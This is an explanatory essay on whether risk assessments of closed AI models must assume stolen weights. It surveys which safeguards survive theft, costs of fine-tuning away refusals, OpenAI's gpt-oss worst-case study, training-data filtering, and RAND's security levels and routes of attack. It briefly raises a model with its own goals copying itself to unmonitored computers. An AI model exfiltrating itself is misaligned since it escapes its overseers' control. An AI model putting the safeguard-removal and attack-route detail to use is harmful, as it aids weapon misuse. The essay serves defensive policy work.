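# Whether risk assessments of closed AI models must assume that the weights could be stolen

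## Which safeguards of a closed model survive theft of its weights

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers, and everyone else sends requests to those servers and gets answers back. When developers assess the dangers of such models before release, they rely heavily on protections that work only on those servers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without these protections. Anyone who writes rules for risk assessment therefore has to decide whether developers must account for possible theft.

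Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, show what is at stake. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the release, the two products share identical weights. Fable is for everyone and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get it. Anthropic treats the model as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The company is not certain of this and assumes it to be on the safe side. It released the model anyway, because it believes that its protections keep the risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible". The protections it lists are:

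- classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers as they pass and block dangerous ones;
- controls on who gets an exemption from the classifiers;
- a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report holes, and threat intelligence;
- ways to respond quickly when someone gets around the safeguards;
- security against theft of the weights.

Suppose a thief has a copy of the weights. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, not on the thief's computers, so the thief needs no exemption from them. Bug bounties and rapid response fix problems in a service the thief isn't using. The last item on the list has already failed. Anthropic's "low" therefore combines two judgements, one about a model that stays on servers the company controls and one about how likely the model is to stay there.

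The successors that Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) are again a single model with two sets of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that the model does not reach the next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI has reasoned in a similar way about hacking. In *Path to Astra*, it rates its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had done much the same for biology in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated that product as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence and switched on the matching safeguards.

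### What a thief gets

Weight theft means any unauthorised copying of the weights; legal texts also call it exfiltration. The thief may be an outside hacker, an employee or the model itself. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a model with goals of its own might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025.

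A thief would be in roughly the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Most of what follows therefore comes from years of research on open-weight models. The parallel is not exact, because closed models are on average more capable. Criminals also have no reputation or customers to lose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that stolen models might circulate without any of the mitigations that accompany an open release.

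Running and retraining the largest models also takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger lies mainly with well-resourced groups, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). But the paper notes that a modified version can spread once it exists. One capable group could modify the model and pass it on to others, though they would still need the hardware to run it.

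In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns knowledge and skills from an enormous quantity of text. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, which includes safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Safety training changes the weights, so a thief who copies the weights copies its effects too. The thief can then change the model's behaviour without the developer's consent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

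Developers themselves train "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the training to refuse, to measure what the models can do. Anthropic gave an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to most of the experts who tested the model for weapons knowledge, and took several of its automated biology scores from that version too, because refusals would have lowered the results. Even this version occasionally refused. Banerjee expects a thief to fine-tune away the safety measures to get a helpful-only model.

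### The safeguards one by one

| Safeguard | Where it works | After theft |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Monitoring of use | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Identity checks and access tiers | Developer's accounts | Gone |
| Account bans | Developer's accounts | Gone |
| Later patches and withdrawal | Developer's servers | Never reach the copy |
| Refusal training | Weights | Comes with the copy, but fine-tuning can remove it |
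| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge | Weights | Comes with the copy, but fine-tuning can reverse it |
| Dangerous material left out of training | A gap in what the weights contain | Survives in part |

**Filters** are programs separate from the model, so a thief who has the weights can run the model without them. A user who sees a refusal cannot tell whether a filter or the model produced it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The model worked without them. Probes, which are small classifiers that look for warning signs in the model's internal computations instead of in its text, also have to be run separately, so a thief can leave them out too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk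 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards of this kind trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Monitoring, identity checks and bans all depend on requests passing through an account. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed offline monitoring as a protection separate from the real-time classifiers, used to catch what they let through. If a thief runs a stolen copy, the developer has no logs to review or account to close, and does not learn what the thief is using the model for or whether the thief is using it at all.

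The developer also loses the ability to patch the stolen copy, which is easier to overlook because the effect shows only with time. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nor can a developer withdraw or update a stolen copy of a closed model. It can keep improving its own service, as Anthropic describes in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, a post on refining the classifiers of a model already in use, but those improvements don't reach the stolen copy.

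**Refusal training** does travel with the weights, so a stolen model would at first still refuse to help with a weapon, but not for long. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on mitigations that safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful questions with compliant answers is sometimes enough to undo it. Some researchers try to make safety training harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues think that a user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could likewise strip the safeguards from stolen weights and redistribute an unconstrained version at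 scale. Experiments have to establish how much this costs for large models and how dangerous the result is.

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that targeted fine-tuning with small datasets may restore that knowledge with fairly modest effort, so unlearning offers little more protection than refusals do.

**Leaving dangerous material out of the training data** is a more durable safeguard, because removing a model's refusals cannot reveal what it never learned. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite two research teams that greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the training text. One of these teams spent less than 1% of the model's training compute on the filter, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A third team tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.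 Casper and colleagues tentatively conclude that filtering out a whole field of science gives durable protection, whereas filtering out narrow topics, or examples of bad behaviour such as toxic language, does not. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need very similar knowledge.

A determined thief can also put the material back. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can supply missing knowledge through fine-tuning or by pasting it into the request, and that a model may work out some of it from harmless facts. But the thief would need to have the material, and a novice probably does not. So this safeguard protects best against the people the CB-1 threshold concerns.

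Leaving dangerous biological knowledge out of the weights is the one safeguard that might survive their theft, but it is commercially awkward. Anthropic sells Mythos to life scientists because the model is good at biology, and it uses filters to keep parts of that ability from the general public. This arrangement requires the knowledge to be in the weights. A developer that wants to serve both biologists and the public with one model therefore has limited room to leave it out.

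Banerjee mentions that a developer could also hide a secret passphrase in the weights, which would trigger a telltale response. If a thief offered the stolen model to the public, the developer could enter the phrase and recognise the model as its own. This would not restrain the model, and it would not help if the thief kept the model private.

### Jailbreaking and distillation

Two other ways of getting around a developer's protections come up in the same discussions, and both leave the weights where they are.

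Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model, the filters or both let through something they should have blocked. The attacker is still a customer whose attempts pass through the developer's systems, so the developer can close the account and fix the weakness. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and says the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer may notice a jailbreak too late, or never, but it has a chance to respond that it would not have after a theft.

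Fine-tuning as a service is a borderline case. A customer sends in training examples, and the developer retrains a private version of the closed model on them. Researchers have elicited harmful behaviour from models this way too, but because the training happens on the developer's machines, the developer can inspect the examples first and refuse the job.

An outsider can distil a closed model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The new model may acquire some of the original's abilities, but the outsider doesn't obtain the weights and cannot train on answers that the filters block. Anthropic counts distillation as a separate category of harm in its threat report. The only misuse of a Fable- or Mythos-class model in that report was illicit distillation.

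### Where theft enters a risk assessment

A risk assessment of an AI model has roughly five steps, as the Mythos 5.1 case illustrates. The assessor first describes a scenario, here a person with basic scientific training trying to make a known biological weapon. The second step is to measure what the model can do. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on a virology test with images, where experts averaged 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The third step is to ask what the safeguards prevent, and the fourth is to judge the remaining risk, which Anthropic considered low but not negligible. The last step is the release decision, in this case to release Fable to everyone and Mythos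 to a vetted few.

Theft matters most at the third step. Tse and colleagues observe that a closed model can tolerate a higher risk threshold than an open one, because safeguards and restricted access absorb some of the risk. A developer can therefore release a closed model that would be too dangerous to publish openly. For a stolen copy most of that allowance disappears, while the measured capability stays the same, and the assessor needs a rule for what to do about it. Three are possible:

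- **Assume-theft rule:** the developer must assess the risk as if a thief already had the weights and had removed the safeguards, however good its security is.
- **Expected-risk rule:** the developer must count the harm that would follow a theft in proportion to how likely the theft is.
- **Proof-of-security rule:** the developer may count safeguards that depend on secret weights only once it has shown that it protects the weights adequately.

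## What a stolen model could do once its safeguards are removed

Each of these rules can require a developer to estimate how much harm a stolen copy could do. Assessors cannot examine a copy that a real thief has modified, so they build a substitute and test it.

### Standing in for the thief

The easiest stand-in for a stolen model without safeguards is a helpful-only version, one that doesn't refuse requests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared open-weight models of half a billion to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous biochemical and hacking ability widened as the models got larger. A developer that tested only the refusing version would therefore underestimate its largest models the most. Testing a helpful-only version could still understate the risk, because a thief might teach the model more biology, give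 it practice at breaking into systems or connect it to better software.

Full elicitation can reveal some of what a stolen model could do. Testers give the model a browser or a terminal, improve their prompts, allow it many attempts and sometimes fine-tune it on the kind of task they are worried about. The EU Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with EU law, requires elicitation. But testers work to a release date, while a thief can keep the copy for years and attach tools that did not exist when the testers finished.

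An assessor can also fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker would. This can underestimate the danger of a stolen model, for instance if a state weapons programme has data that the developer lacks. It can also overestimate the danger, because the developer's own engineers probably know better than almost any thief how to train the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

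In 2025, OpenAI tried harmful fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b while preparing to publish its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The team did that training with OpenAI's methods, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at tasks.

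The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and it kept its ability to answer hard science questions. For biology, the team trained it to search the web while it answered public and in-house question sets and looked for deliberate mistakes in laboratory protocols (written instructions for experiments). For hacking, the model practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which contestants exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It had a terminal and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

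The team compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level in both fields. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If even the worst-case version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. The team also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three models from Chinese developers that anyone could already download. If gpt-oss was hardly better than those, publishing it would add little danger.

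| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (written questions on creating a biological threat) | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge (know-how that is hard to find in writing) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
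| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in protocols not available online) | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The version meant for release scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the team had trained it on that task.

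In hacking, the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Other ways of raising the score added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-resourced attacker searching source code in private might accept that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

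Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and browsing moved the work forward only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. So OpenAI could probably have learned most of what it did about this model by testing a helpful-only version with a browser, without the more elaborate training.

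Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In the conference version, Wallace et al. (2026) instead wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm "is limited".

The test fell short of a worst case. The training data was fairly small and patchy, the tools were basic, and the team did not try to teach the model the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. These gaps may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. But the team did not retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Wallace and colleagues also warned against looking only at how much a new model adds to existing ones, since a series of small increases could bring open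 models to High or Critical levels without any single release standing out.

### From an open release to a theft

The same method suits a stolen closed model because a thief is in nearly the same position as someone who downloads an open one. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the research group EleutherAI about filtering training data, suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where users reach a model through interfaces that the developer monitors. A thief can run the model without that monitoring. The well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study may even resemble a thief more than the average person who downloads a model, since a group that can break into a leading AI company probably has money and skilled staff.

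OpenAI could use o3 for comparison because o3 was a stronger model whose risk level it had already settled. But a developer assessing its own strongest model has no stronger one to compare it with, so it has to measure the model against human experts or a fixed danger threshold.

Theft also differs from open release in its balance of harms and benefits. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the deaths that a dangerous open model might cause against the benefits of releasing it. A theft brings few of those benefits, but if the thieves keep the copy to themselves, fewer people can misuse it than after an open release. An estimate of harm after theft therefore needs an assumption about who ends up with the model.

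### What it costs to remove safety training

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Another team did something similar with only about a hundred examples. The price has since fallen, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports that it cost about $9 to weaken the refusals of gpt-oss-120b and about $25 to weaken those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, including the cost of generating the training examples.

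Other studies measure the effort of removing safeguards in training examples or time. Microsoft (2026) found that training on a single prompt was enough to undo the safety behaviour of 15 open models. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) needed a deliberately harmful model to build a defence. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four data-centre graphics chips (GPUs).

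All these models are smaller than the largest closed ones, and retraining a larger model costs more. But even if retraining a frontier model cost a thousand times as much as retraining gpt-oss-120b, it would still cost only about $9,000, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker. Retraining may also leave little of the safety training in place. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported in July 2026 that open models whose refusals had been removed had almost no guardrails left.

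Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. Two of the best-known methods are TAR, which trains a model to keep refusing after simulated attacks, and SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested both against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM complied 2% of the time before the attack and 73% after it. With TAR, the figure rose from 5% to 26%. Kuo and colleagues explain that such defences leave the harmful knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can reach it in other ways. Their own improvement reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%.

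*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a model that gives detailed but badly flawed answers if somebody removes its refusals. After two kinds of attack on a protected 14-billion-parameter model, between 53% and 65% of its answers contained a fatal flaw, compared with 7% to 8% for an unprotected one. The attackers' own measure of success did not reflect the flaws. But an expert might spot them, and a thief would still get a fair number of sound answers. An assessor who counts how often a model complies, without checking whether its answers are right, could also overestimate the danger.

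None of this gives an assessor much reason to count refusal training as a safeguard after a theft. The harm a stolen model could do depends mainly on its knowledge and capabilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the most thorough public test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology removed. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models scored near chance on some of the biology questions but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

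O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they were missing. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. This took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

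This is much better than refusal training, but 34 GPU-hours is a small effort. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on safeguards against biological misuse, puts the computing cost at about $200. The filtered models are known to have withstood that much, so breaking them may cost more. Good training data could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, belongs to a set of test materials that cost more than $200,000 to make.

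Filtering did not stop the models from making good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them one. Adding a second safeguard after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about whether a far more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

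This weakness could be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive information in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. That might make it commercially easier to serve both biologists and the public with one model. A thief who took only the weights would get the model without the database and would have to find the information elsewhere.

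OpenAI's result with gpt-oss looks less encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and whose data had not been reduced in this way. This is weak evidence against strict filtering, since a model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. But it does show that assessors should ask how much data a developer removed before they count filtering as a reduction in risk.

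Moonshot, a Beijing company, has applied the idea to hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It announced the curbs in October 2026 along with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model in its size class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain between the two models, and the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

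Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Moonshot therefore probably did not filter the text the base model first learned from. The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot trained it, before any attacker could improve it.

O'Brien (2026) calls Moonshot's results "pretty weak" and has become more doubtful about filtering in general. He now worries that his own paper was too optimistic. He thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can put the missing material back, and that aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. The same objections apply to stolen weights, so an assessor should assume that even strict filtering offers little protection against a well-equipped group.

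### What limits a thief

The weights are easier to store than to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes as a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes roughly a dozen GPUs of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used just to hold the weights in memory.

How much the need for hardware limits the harm from a stolen model depends on what the thief wants to do. Someone who wants advice about a pathogen needs only one working copy, even if it runs slowly. A group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once has to run many copies, so it must own a lot of hardware or rent it from a provider that might notice what it is doing.

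A lack of skill is less likely to stop an attacker than it once was. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the expertise needed for fine-tuning a fragile barrier, because AI companies are deliberately building models that can do AI research. In 2025, O'Brien thought that models gave little extra help to an attacker who could already search for information. By autumn 2026, he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, although he already knew how to code. A thief could get the same kind of help from an openly available model or, once its refusals were gone, from the stolen one. An attacker would still have to make a biological weapon in a physical laboratory, and that requirement may stop poorly funded attackers more often than the price of computing does.

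A stolen model also loses its advantage as open-weight models catch up with it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that still holds, a thief's lead over people who download an open model lasts about as long. An assessor can estimate the lead by testing the models already available. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, did this for hacking shortly before the model's weights were due to be released.

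A stolen model can still be dangerous after newer models overtake it. If it can help a novice make a known biological weapon today, it can probably still do so in five years. Its hacking ability may become outdated sooner, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. A thief can also keep improving the copy with new data and tools.

Any protection inside the weights gets cheaper to break over time. In the essay on tamper resistance, combined estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms imply that computing costs fall about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a safeguard meant to keep out an attacker with $10,000 three years from now must cost roughly $700,000 to break today. If only hardware improves, the figure is about $27,000, still more than a hundred times the $200 of fine-tuning that the filtered models withstood.

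## How well frontier developers can protect their weights

The risk of harm from a stolen model depends partly on how hard its weights are to steal. Most discussions of this use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024). The report is based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

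### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes according to the resources behind them. The classes range from amateurs (OC1) to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities (OC5). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

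The classes describe operations, so a country can appear in more than one. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but rarely mount OC5 operations. So whether a developer is safe from China, for example, depends on how badly China wants the model.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level (SL):

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
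|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who accessed what |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews; bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; sign-off by several people; an insider-threat programme |
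| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

To reach a level, a developer must also take the measures required at every lower level. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but it is less confident about SL5, which it defines as a system for which someone could plausibly make that claim. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

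RAND presents the measures as a benchmark and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company might get the same protection in other ways. It might also implement every measure and still have its weights stolen, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

### Routes to the weights

The report lists 38 ways to attack, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about;
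- using existing credentials, for example by tricking an employee out of a password;
- undermining the access control system itself, for example through a backdoor in its encryption;
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a second, less secure copy of the weights;
- attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the system run code;
- reaching closed-off networks or data, for example by picking up the signals that hardware gives off;
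- physical access, from planted devices to an armed break-in;
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services;
- recruiting people through bribery or extortion, or placing a spy in a job.

Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others depend on small lapses outside the target's own systems. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

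AI companies are exposed in the same way. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (October 2026) that red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's workplace chat, Slack, through flaws in third-party products. An intruder could learn from those chats who has access to the weights and how they use that access, though this is still far from copying a model.

RAND's experts also scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed at one kind of attack on an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score does not mean that theft is likely. An attack with a low score could still succeed if many groups try it.

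The scores are more useful for showing where the defences have to change. Eight routes are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those routes. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that matter most here.

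### What it would take to stop a state

Moving from SL3 to SL4 changes how a company works. SL3 mostly requires stricter versions of familiar practices, with fewer people given access to the weights and two independent layers of security. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The developer must shrink the exposed part of the system until its staff can check all of it, often by hand. The developer also needs four independent layers of security, because a state may hold many zero-days at once.

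One SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the network, so that a file as large as the model's weights takes a long time to copy. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. If a device at the edge of the network let out only one megabyte per second, copying it would take about 18 days, which would give defenders time to notice. The model might still be able to answer customers, because text is tiny by comparison. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

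Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it and lets only approved code use the data, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer cannot simply read the weights. The experts agreed that this was a major improvement, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The main difficulty was securing a model while keeping it in commercial use. A developer can store a spare copy on a network with no outside connection, but a model that serves millions of customers has to receive their requests. Some of the experts disputed the upper half of the scale, either because they thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker or because they thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

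RAND has since become more optimistic about SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility for running finished models and says developers could build one today with proven technology. The facility would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and components whose key properties engineers have proved mathematically. But it would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step RAND proposes is detailed design and prototyping, and the work does not yet protect any chatbot that is open to the public.

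Thiergart and colleagues are preparing for SL5 at AI companies as part of a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. In their draft, they thank security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributions. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept in even more isolated enclaves within that network, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

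*AI Security Priorities* asked experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. They considered a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI more important than any technical measure.

Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds a parallel set of levels for protecting the research know-how behind the models. It keeps the existing levels for weights but renames them WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level". Know-how is harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give it away in a conversation. A developer could therefore guard its weights well and still lose much of what a rival needs to build a similar model.

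### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the information to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. If the ratings are right, the companies can keep out most criminal groups but cannot reliably stop government hackers.

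Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, was harsher than the unnamed sources. She told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully" at SL3, a level she called well below what a company needs against a state like China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also places both below SL3. Because SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, a company that falls just short of it may be exposed to its own employees as well as to foreign governments.

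Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. She thought they could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic objected to the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation. An outside reviewer can read the company's publications, interview current and former staff, study past incidents and examine whatever is visible from the internet, but can't establish from these whether an alarm works, how many people can actually access the weights or whether somebody has left an extra copy on a research server.

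An outsider can often tell that a company lacks something a level requires, because the company says so or because the measure would be hard to hide. Confirming that everything required is in place and working is much harder. An outside review is therefore better at showing that a company has not reached SL4 than at deciding whether it is at SL3 or slightly below. Anthropic hardly disputes that it has not reached SL4, since in its August risk report it places state attackers with new zero-day attacks outside the scope of its safeguards.

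EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies and not to individual models. This is a drawback for a risk assessment, because a single rating for the whole company hides differences between models and between the settings in which they are kept. A developer might guard its newest model more strictly than its older ones. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model, including training, research, public service and installation at another organisation, and a developer might protect the weights better in its own data centre than at a partner's.

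Both companies are trying to improve. In November, Constantin wrote in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that OpenAI was reportedly hiring from the CIA. This fits RAND's advice that a company at SL4 needs people with experience of intelligence agencies. Changes to buildings and hardware will take longer than hiring.

### Known leaks and escapes

There is still no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer's own systems. Coverage of the December 2026 reviews includes warnings of a possible theft but no reports of an actual one.

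RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and another from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so nobody had to break in. A developer that shares its weights with partners depends on their security as well as its own.

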